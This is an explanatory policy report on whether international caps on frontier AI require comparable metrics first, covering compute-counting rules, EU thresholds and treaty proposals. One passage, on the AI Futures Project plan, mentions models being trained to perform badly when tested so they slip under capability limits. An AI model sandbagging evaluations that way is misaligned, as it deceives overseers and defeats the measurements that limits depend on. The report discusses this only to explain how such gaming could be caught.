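# Whether International Limits on Frontier AI Need Comparable Metrics First

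## What would an international limit on frontier AI have to measure?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. A limit on frontier AI is a rule that forbids or delays building or using a system beyond a stated threshold. A cap is a limit set as a maximum quantity.

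More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", as reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing down if that became necessary, because such tools do not yet exist and no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not call for a pause. One thing missing is a measure of how capable a system is, or how much computation went into it, that is comparable across companies and countries. People disagree about whether governments need such a measure before they can set a limit.

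### How developers build a frontier model

Developers build a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a program called a tokenizer cuts an enormous body of text into short pieces called tokens, often a word or part of a word. A neural network repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make its next predictions slightly better. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The resulting base model is good at continuing a text but unreliable at following instructions.

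Post-training turns the base model into a usable system. It includes fine-tuning, further training on examples of the behaviour the developers want, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to success. Afterwards the developer or a customer may connect the system to tools such as a web browser or a place to run code. A model with good tools and a lot of computing power can often finish work that the same model fails at in a plain chat window. Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model to show its full ability.

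A limit could apply before, during or after training, or to how a model is used, and the choice determines what governments would have to measure. Before training there is no model to test, so governments that wanted to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system would have to rely on the developer's planned inputs. During training they could also measure the partly trained model. After training they could test the model and forbid its release, but by then the system exists and the developer may already be using it internally. They could instead restrict only certain uses of the model.

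### The parts of a limit

The parts of a limit are easy to see in a fishing quota. Suppose two countries share a stock of cod and agree that each may take up to 10,000 tonnes a year. The thing limited is cod from that stock, the unit is the tonne, and the line is 10,000.

That is still not enough to run the quota, because crews gut fish at sea, so a tonne of cod on the quay weighed more than a tonne in the water. The agreement therefore also needs a counting rule, which fixes how an item is counted whatever its true condition. Here, officials might multiply the landed weight by 1.2. The true ratio varies from fish to fish, but this matters little because both countries use the same factor. The agreement also needs a check (inspectors at the ports) and a response to a breach, such as taking any overshoot off next year's quota. A cap on the computation used to train a model would need the same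 six parts.

| Part | Cod quota | Imaginary cap on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Thing limited | Cod from one named sea | A single training run |
| Unit | Tonnes | FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) |
| Line | 10,000 a year | 10^26, for example |
| Counting rule | Landed weight times 1.2 | Which stages count: pretraining alone, or post-training and failed attempts too |
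| Check | Inspectors at the ports | Access to data centres or to records of chip use |
| Response | A smaller quota next year | A halt to the run, or talks between the parties |

A loose definition of a training run can make a limit on training compute meaningless. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP per run, a developer could use 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and then another 6 × 10^25 for what it calls a separate post-training run. The finished system would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the developer would have broken no rule.

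A threshold is the value of a metric at which a duty or a prohibition begins. The duty may be as light as notifying someone, and a threshold that only requires notification can use a cruder measurement than one that shuts down a project worth billions of dollars.

### Existing, comparable, checkable, accepted

A metric is a defined procedure for assigning a number to a system or an activity. It can have four distinct properties, which people often confuse when arguing about AI limits.

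A metric exists once somebody has written down a procedure and can carry it out, as any harbour with a scale can do for weighing fish. It is comparable if equal catches get the same reading whoever weighs them, so the weights are not comparable if one country weighs its cod whole and another weighs it gutted. A rival can check the metric if its inspectors have access to the scale, or to other evidence that would expose a false reading. The parties have accepted the metric when they agree to use it to decide whether somebody has broken the rule.

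A metric can have one of these properties without the others. AI developers already test their own models for dangerous abilities, so metrics exist, but if two companies use different questions and put different amounts of work into elicitation, a score of 40% at both is weak evidence that their models have similar abilities. If two governments defined a FLOP identically and counted FLOPs accurately inside secret facilities, their totals would be comparable, but neither could check the other's. A rival can count data centres fairly well by satellite, but the count is a poor basis for comparison because one building may hold ten times as many chips as the next.

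Accepting a metric is a political decision, and governments can accept one that is inaccurate. They may prefer a number they know is rough, because both sides can see it, to an exact one that neither trusts. The claim that limits must wait for metrics therefore depends on which properties the metrics must have. It is close to trivial if it means only that a numerical cap needs some number, but much stronger and more open to dispute if it means that the number must rank every developer's systems correctly before talks can succeed.

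### Three families of candidates

Candidate metrics for frontier AI fall into three groups. Training compute, the number of FLOP used to train a model, measures inputs and serves as a proxy for capability, which is what the parties care about. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, and testers usually combine them into an evaluation battery. Perplexity, which OpenAI has proposed, measures how badly a model predicts held-out text (text kept out of its training). A model that gives every correct next token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better.

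The logarithm of perplexity is the average prediction loss per token, which developers already track during pretraining. The three families of metrics are therefore useful at different stages. A government could ask about compute before a training run begins and about prediction loss during it. Capability evaluations are most informative after post-training, and they need repeating when someone gives the system better tools.

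### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No binding international limit on frontier AI exists. Governments have issued several declarations and started a process at the United Nations, and the United States and China have an unwritten understanding about military uses.

The longest-running forum is a series of global AI summits, held in Britain, South Korea and France before Delhi in February 2026. There, 86 countries signed a statement that highlighted voluntary initiatives and contained no concrete commitment to regulate, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The United States signed it, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

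Governments came closer to the idea of a limit on 21 September, when President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement with 22 signatories. The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

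The leaders' text specifies no threshold, unit or test, and it does not call these thresholds "defined", as press accounts sometimes do. Crossing one would lead to a meeting rather than a ban. The statement is not binding, and governments would have to negotiate the technical details if they took the idea further (Hindustan Times, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch. By about 20 November the signatories had grown to 32 states and the European Commission, according to figures from Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, reported in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

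The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November, deals more directly with comparability. Its wording is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories, which include governments and AI companies, commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings "in a standardized format to ensure comparability" and to create a public repository for them. Developers also promise mechanisms for shutting down models under their control during training, during internal use and after release. They make a weaker promise on outside evaluation, which they will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

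*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the signatories had set no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. Even if everyone kept the Paris promises and companies published their results in the same format, no score, however alarming, would put a company in breach. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed at that point, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

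He gave those figures in a video message to a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, which the United Nations co-hosted on 23 November. dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) reports that the General Assembly had already established two standing bodies for AI in August 2025, a scientific panel to assess the evidence and an annual global dialogue for governments. At Bridgetown, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to go further and "develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk with independent oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he wants the framework to include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models.

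Guterres also told the summit that he wanted national approaches to work together through "comparable assessments and common terminology", without a single model, as WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported. Smaller states have made similar requests. At a United Nations meeting on AI, Costa Rica proposed that countries agree on shared terms and comparable risk classifications before the 2027 dialogue, and work towards recognising one another's tests and audits.

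The one-year deadline is not a deadline for a limit. Gill described the proposed framework as a structure within which countries can build their own safety institutions, not as a treaty or a regulation. The Bridgetown closing statement is a political appeal, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to carry the proposal through.

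Any limit that left out the United States and China would leave out most of the frontier, and those two governments have mostly dealt with each other directly. In September Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, as reported by Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

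The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. It also quoted Trump's declaration that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

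The Shenzhen understanding is a rule about use, and it needs no capability score because compliance depends on whether a human took part in the decision. It still lacks most of what a working limit needs. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the two governments have not settled which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough, and neither has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

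## Why might a common measure have to come first?

Unlike the Shenzhen understanding, a limit on building powerful models seems to need a capability score. If two governments agree not to allow models above a certain level, each has to be able to tell when the other has passed it. Many people conclude that the measure has to come before the limit, but they mean different things by this, and different evidence would disprove each version.

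### Three versions of the claim

The strongest version, the negotiation claim, is that governments cannot reach any agreement without a common metric, meaning a comparable one that all parties have accepted. The reasoning is that negotiators will not recommend a deal if they cannot tell how much each side is giving up. The claim would be false if even one pair of rivals had accepted a restriction that required a sacrifice from both while they measured the restricted thing differently or not at all.

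American AI companies have accepted duties first and left measurement for later. At the end of September they signed a voluntary framework with the Trump administration, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models during training and use, work with an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported. They did not agree on a common testing method and left standards to later meetings. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), on 3 December they agreed to have an external auditor by the end of the month and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The accord counts against the negotiation claim for agreements in general, but not for limits, because it caps nothing and involves only one government.

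The weaker claim, about durability, is that governments can sign a limit without a common metric, but it will not last, because each side will interpret the rule in its own favour and suspect the other of doing the same. An agreement that lasted for years without a common metric would refute this only if at least one party had both a reason and an opportunity to cheat, since a treaty can also survive because nobody wants what it bans. A treaty's collapse is poor evidence for the claim unless a dispute over measurement caused it, because governments also leave treaties when their interests change.

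The efficiency claim, which is weaker still, is that a limit can work without a common metric but is cheaper to run and fairer with one. Parties without one need wider safety margins, more intrusive inspections or longer arguments to compensate. The claim would fail if agreements with a common metric cost just as much to run, or if building the metric took so long that the delay did more harm than the metric prevented.

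The three claims lead to different advice. If the negotiation claim is true, diplomats have to wait for engineers to develop a common metric. If only the durability claim is true, governments could sign now, provided the metric is ready before the first serious dispute. The efficiency claim does not settle whether the metric or the agreement should come first.

### The case for building the tools first

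The "Pacing the Frontier" statement, published on 28 July 2026, comes close to a measure-first position. Its signatories asked for tools to control the speed of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The statement had 1,324 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Its full text is in thezvi's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, which also records endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic as companies.

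They treat tools as a precondition for slowing down, but they do not mention a metric or ask governments to postpone talks until one exists. Governments could negotiate while the tools are being built. Experts cited in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) say the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

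Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that AI companies cannot simply slow down by themselves because they face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. Both would prefer slowing down together to racing each other. But each does best by racing while the other slows, and worst by slowing while the other races, so both race. They can escape if each slows only for as long as the other does. That requires each to be able to check what the other is doing, but it does not obviously require a score that ranks both companies' models on one scale.

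Signers disagree about how much measurement is needed. *Pacing the Frontier*, compiled by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), collects public comments from seventy of them. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, wrote that any scheme must rest on measurable assessments, avoid "arbitrary thresholds that fail to capture true risk", and be built and tested before a crisis. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI wants oversight to be measurable and verifiable for private models as well as public ones, since rules for public models alone could push the most advanced capabilities out of sight. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thinks coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the companies all see that the others want to slow down too. On his account, they lack knowledge of one another's intentions, and the statement provides some of it.

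OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since argued more clearly for agreeing on a measure first. In November he called for an industry standard with a first limit on development "measured by some key metric we can track across labs", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. He proposed perplexity as the metric. Developers could go past the limit once their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached a milestone, but he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Companies that accepted his metric would therefore still have to settle most of the terms of an agreement.

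A stricter argument is that outsiders must be able to observe AI development independently before governments can usefully discuss restricting it. Outsiders have managed this with satellite navigation. When Europe's Galileo system failed for about a week in July 2019, volunteers soon built a public network of receivers to monitor the satellites. They needed no treaty because Galileo broadcasts its signal to everyone and the European Union publishes the format. The useful signals from an AI data centre, such as records of what the chips are doing, stay inside the building unless the operator releases them. Independent measurement of a rival's AI development would therefore need access that only a law or an agreement is likely to provide. This is a serious problem for the strict argument, because some agreement would have to be in place before the measurement could begin.

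### Benchmarks as diplomacy

Governments could also make the metric the subject of their first agreement. Ian Reynolds proposes this for military AI in *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, published by the think tank CSIS. He wants experts from several countries to build shared benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for uses such as early warning of a nuclear attack, where every government has an interest in other countries' systems working properly. He regards this work as a confidence-building measure, like the limited steps the United States and the Soviet Union took during the Cold War to make accidents and misunderstandings less likely.

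Shared benchmarks of this kind would help governments practise cooperating before they attempt anything harder. But Reynolds notes that states may hide poor results to protect their reputation, or stay away to avoid revealing what they can do. A cap on frontier AI would also create the opposite incentive, because a developer close to the limit would want its model to score badly. Success with benchmarks for reliability would therefore be only modest evidence that rivals could share a benchmark for capability.

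### The case for slowing down first

Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy organisation AI Safety Connect, argues instead in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that a slowdown must come first. It would give time to build ways of detecting secret development, independent assessments of dangerous capabilities and a shared system for monitoring incidents. He would begin with voluntary pledges between companies and move to binding rules later.

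He does want a shared vocabulary for AI risk settled early. His precedent is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed on common definitions and a forum for comparing data but set no binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. About seven weeks later, researchers published the discovery of the ozone hole, and roughly two years after that, governments agreed on a binding treaty, the Montreal Protocol. This sequence fits the idea that definitions help, but it doesn't show that they were necessary, because the alarming discovery might have led to a treaty without them.

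*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives a more detailed plan for setting limits first. It argues that the US government could require companies to slow down today with "essentially no further preparation". The simplest version is a temporary rule that companies must use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which leaves none for training new models. A looser version would reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose results the companies must publish. Auditors with extensive access would check how the companies used their chips.

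No one has to score a model to enforce either rule. The group proposes that the government develop capability measurements in the meantime, perhaps based on an index combining many benchmarks, and use them to tighten or relax the percentages. It expects companies to try to game the scores, for example by training a model to do badly when tested, and suggests private benchmarks and extra fine-tuning to catch this.

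This is good evidence that a limit can start before anyone agrees on a measure of capability, but much weaker evidence about rival states. The plan still requires measuring the share of computing power that goes to each use, and it relies on a government that can send auditors into companies and punish them. The United States and China have no such authority over each other. The group considers its ideas promising for international use too, but with changes.

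People who want to limit first also worry about waiting too long. The Asilomar process, a series of discussions between AI laboratories, governments and weapons experts, aims for arms control before governance has caught up. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), there is considerably less room for restraint once AI capabilities are released or nuclear planners adopt them. Even a perfect metric would be much less useful after that point.

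Others doubt that either order will work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A reliable check might change China's answer if it refuses because it doubts the Americans would keep their side, but no metric would help if China would refuse under any conditions. The economics blog Noahpinion instead questions whether companies are close to automating AI research, whether this would be seriously dangerous and whether slowing down is a good response. Better measurement could help settle the first question, but governments would still have to decide how to respond.

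### What a metric does in an agreement

Once an agreement exists, a metric can show that the bargain is fair, trigger duties, expose breaches and allow the parties to update the limit. Each use places different requirements on the metric.

Fairness depends most on rivals measuring compute in comparable ways, at least if both face the same cap. Suppose one country always counts 30% too much compute and the other counts correctly. Under an equal cap, the first has to stop before its actual compute reaches the limit. If each country instead promises to cut its compute by a fifth from last year's level, the 30% error cancels out because it inflates both years equally, so each country only needs to count the same way from year to year. But a percentage cut preserves any existing lead, so the country that is behind may want to know how far behind it is before it signs, which requires comparing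 the two countries' compute.

A measurement is a good trigger for a duty only if it reflects the danger. Many companies have already made if-then commitments, such as a promise to pause training if a model reaches some dangerous ability before safeguards are ready. Each company can apply such a rule using its own test. Miailhe notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds without a common benchmark, and complains that they change them as competition intensifies. Fixed, public thresholds would address that complaint even if they differed between companies. Accuracy is the harder problem. In a 2025 call for research proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy warned that if-then commitments rely on accurate capability evaluations and that the existing evaluations were not mature enough. Even a perfectly comparable test would be a bad trigger if a dangerous model could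 pass it.

To expose a breach, an inspector needs access to evidence and a measurement that can contradict the developer's, so the two measurements have to be comparable. If the developer counts only the final training run and the inspector also counts failed attempts, a difference between their totals doesn't prove a breach. Inspectors in China and the United States could in principle follow different counting rules, as long as each used the same rules as the party under inspection.

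Updating the limit depends mainly on consistent measurement over time. The newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, argues that perplexity scores need not be comparable across companies at first, because the most useful information is how they change between models in the same family. If every company's scores start improving twice as fast, governments have a reason to revisit the limit, even though they cannot tell which company leads. They would need comparable scores to know how far the most advanced company had gone.

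### How much error can a cap tolerate?

Even a comparable metric will be somewhat inaccurate. Suppose the parties cap each training run at 10^26 FLOP, and inspectors' counts can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. A run that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP might be measured at 10^26, so a cautious party that never wants to appear over the cap would stop at 5 × 10^25. A run that used 10^26 might be measured at 2 × 10^26, so only a higher reading proves a breach. Readings between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a fourfold range, can't show whether a run complied.

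This unclear zone spans a factor of four in training compute, which is probably nine to twelve months of growth at the current rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. At fivefold growth, compute quadruples in just over ten months.

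The width of the zone is the error factor multiplied by itself, so it grows quickly as counts get worse:

| Counts may be wrong by a factor of | Cautious party stops at (FLOP) | Reading that proves a breach (FLOP) | Width of the unclear zone | Growth it covers at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.1 × 10^25 | above 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.2× | 6 weeks |
| 1.5 | 6.7 × 10^25 | above 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.25× | 6 months |
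| 2 | 5 × 10^25 | above 2 × 10^26 | 4× | 10 months |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | above 3 × 10^26 | 9× | 16 months |

The cap is an illustration, and companies have already passed it. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The ratios would be the same at any level, but the time each ratio represents could change. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in compute, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach a practical maximum of about nine months around 2027. Without that contribution, compute would grow roughly threefold a year and a fourfold increase would take about 15 months, though developers might make up the difference with more chips.

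A developer that cheats can gain more than the table suggests. If it can push the measurement error in its own favour, it can use 4 × 10^26 FLOP and still produce a reading of 2 × 10^26, which is too low to prove a violation. It would then have used eight times as much compute as the cautious party.

Whether the parties can tolerate this error depends first on the amount of compute at which experts expect serious danger. If that is only above 10^27 FLOP, even the largest undetected violation would stay below it, and the error is tolerable. If it is 1.5 × 10^26, the error is too large, and the parties should either lower the cap or improve the count. They could also require only notification at 5 × 10^25, where a false alarm does little harm, and force a halt only for readings above 2 × 10^26.

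Repeating the count can help if the errors are random. Four independent counts would reduce the error from a factor of two to about 1.4, and narrow the unclear zone to a factor of two, or five months of growth. Repeating the count would not help with an error built into the counting method, because every count would contain it.

An error of that kind does little harm between rivals if both make it. If both countries' methods double the true figure, both stop at 5 × 10^25. The cap is then tighter than they intended, but they can correct that by raising the number. If one country's method doubles the true figure and the other's halves it, the first must stop at 5 × 10^25 while the second can go on to 2 × 10^26, even though both report honestly. The second country can use four times the compute, a lead of about ten months at the current pace. The two governments could remove that advantage by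 adopting the same counting rule, even an inaccurate one.

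## Can training compute be counted the same way everywhere?

Any shared rule for counting training compute has to work with estimates, because developers rarely record every operation their chips perform. They usually estimate the total from either the chips or the model, and the two methods seldom agree exactly.

### Two ways to count one run

The hardware count multiplies the number of chips (N), the number of seconds they ran (L), the most operations each chip can perform per second (H), and the share of that peak the chips achieved, known as utilisation (U):

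C = N × L × H × U

The model count needs only the number of parameters (P), which are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and the number of training tokens (D):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

To predict one token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, or about six in total. The European Commission (2025) gives both formulas in the annex to its guidelines for developers of general-purpose AI models.

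Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024, to calculate its training compute both ways. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the model count is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The hardware count starts from the 30.84 million chip-hours Meta reported on Nvidia's H100, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the chips could have done at most 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Meta put its utilisation at roughly 40%, which gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 16% more than the model count. The 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its own worked examples gives 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 45% more than the model count.

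Much of the gap comes from utilisation, which outsiders often have to guess. The hardware count can also include work the final model did not need, such as steps repeated after a crash. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared both counts for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The standard deviation was 0.68, so the gap was much wider for some models. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. They also warn that no standard method covers all the ways developers now build and train models.

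The model count can be far too high for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25, eighteen times too much. A treaty could prevent this error by specifying in one sentence that only active parameters count, but its negotiators would have to know about the problem.

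The Commission lets developers use any method as long as they believe the true total is within 30% of the figure they report. Two honest developers could therefore report the same run as 0.77 and 1.43 times its true size. Those figures differ by a factor of almost 1.9, which is equivalent to between four and five months of growth in training compute.

### What belongs in the total

The choice of which computation to count can change the total more than the choice of formula. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. The Commission's general rule is that developers should include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, and its list of inclusions and exceptions shows how many decisions a counting rule requires.

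If a developer trains on synthetic data, meaning text or other examples that an AI model generated, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including compute spent on examples the developer discarded. It exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. Whether the compute behind a dataset counts can therefore depend on whether its creator published it.

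The guidelines also exclude computation that helped only because people learned something from it. So a developer that abandons a run halfway and begins a new one can leave out the first, unless the new run starts from the old parameters. Developers can also leave out evaluations and the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

The largest exception may be for distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. In a treaty, this exception would matter most if the teacher predated the cap or came from a country outside the agreement. A student trained with compute well under the cap could then gain much of the ability of a model far above it.

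Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem, because the model's practice attempts use compute without changing its parameters. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move in its practice games, and only about 10^11 to learn from that move. A rule that counted only the compute used to change parameters would miss more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues would include the search, because the practice games depended on the program's current ability and would have been much less useful for training anything else.

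Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining, 5 × 10^24 on changing the parameters during post-training, 2 × 10^25 on attempts during reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10^25 on private synthetic data. It also abandoned an earlier run after 2 × 10^25, and the teacher took 2 × 10^26 to train. The developer's total then depends on the rule:

| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Under a cap of 10^26? |
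|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| All changes to the final model's parameters | 5.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Also reinforcement learning attempts and private synthetic data (close to the Commission's rule) | 9 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Also the abandoned run | 1.1 × 10^26 | No |
| Also the teacher's training | 3.1 × 10^26 | No |

The totals differ by a factor of six without any counting error. Two governments could each apply their own rule honestly and disagree about whether this developer broke the cap.

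They would also have to agree on precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Chips work faster at lower precision. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally. If a treaty instead gave an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one, a developer could fit twice as much training under the cap by switching to 8 bits, provided the model's quality did not suffer.

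### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers can dispute the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as subject to the same duties.

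Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An amendment in July delayed other parts of the Act but did not change the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

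The Commission uses a much lower threshold to help decide which models are general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that this threshold was 10^22 FLOP in a consultation draft and 10^23 in the final guidelines. Companies that modify somebody else's model generally become responsible for the result if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

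The European rules are good evidence that a government can attach duties to a rough count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is currently the best metric for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny, partly because regulators can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. Erben and colleagues would use it to find the ten to twenty most advanced models, and they recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 because 10^25 would catch too many older ones. A mistaken count matters less when compute is used this way, since regulators can then examine the model more closely. The European rules also rely on authority over companies, which Washington and Beijing lack over each other's companies.

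### Thresholds in treaty proposals

Proposals for international agreements would use compute to ban training runs outright. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys eight proposals for such agreements or for ways to verify them. Four specify thresholds: *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and a draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk.

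| Proposal | Ban on runs above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Limit on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Ban above 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Ban above 10^20 FLOP per second |

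The compute thresholds in the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand, far more than the average 1.4-fold gap between the two counting methods. Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would be legal under two of these proposals but about 500 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

Two proposals with the same cap can also allow very different training speeds. A developer would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP at Miotti and colleagues' maximum speed, but less than four months at Aguirre's. A limit on speed gives other countries time to notice a forbidden run before it finishes.

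### The MIRI draft

The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is the most detailed of the four. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by capability, but they chose FLOP because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, whereas operations are fairly easy to define and measure.

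Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval, and the developer would have to provide its training code, access to its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing. *Article IV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a more lenient version of the same article. It treats a run as approved if the international authority doesn't respond within 30 days, although the authority can extend the deadline.

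The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, mainly of models that already exist. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had open weights that anyone could download. A treaty could not recall those copies, but it could stop people from improving them substantially. The limit applies to each run separately, so developers could try to evade it by splitting the work, but they would need approval for every run above 10^22 FLOP.

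The MIRI draft's rule on precision differs from the Commission's. Under the draft, developers would report either their raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A 32-bit operation would therefore count twice, but only once under the Commission's rule. An 8-bit operation would count once under both, so developers could not fit more operations under the cap by lowering precision.

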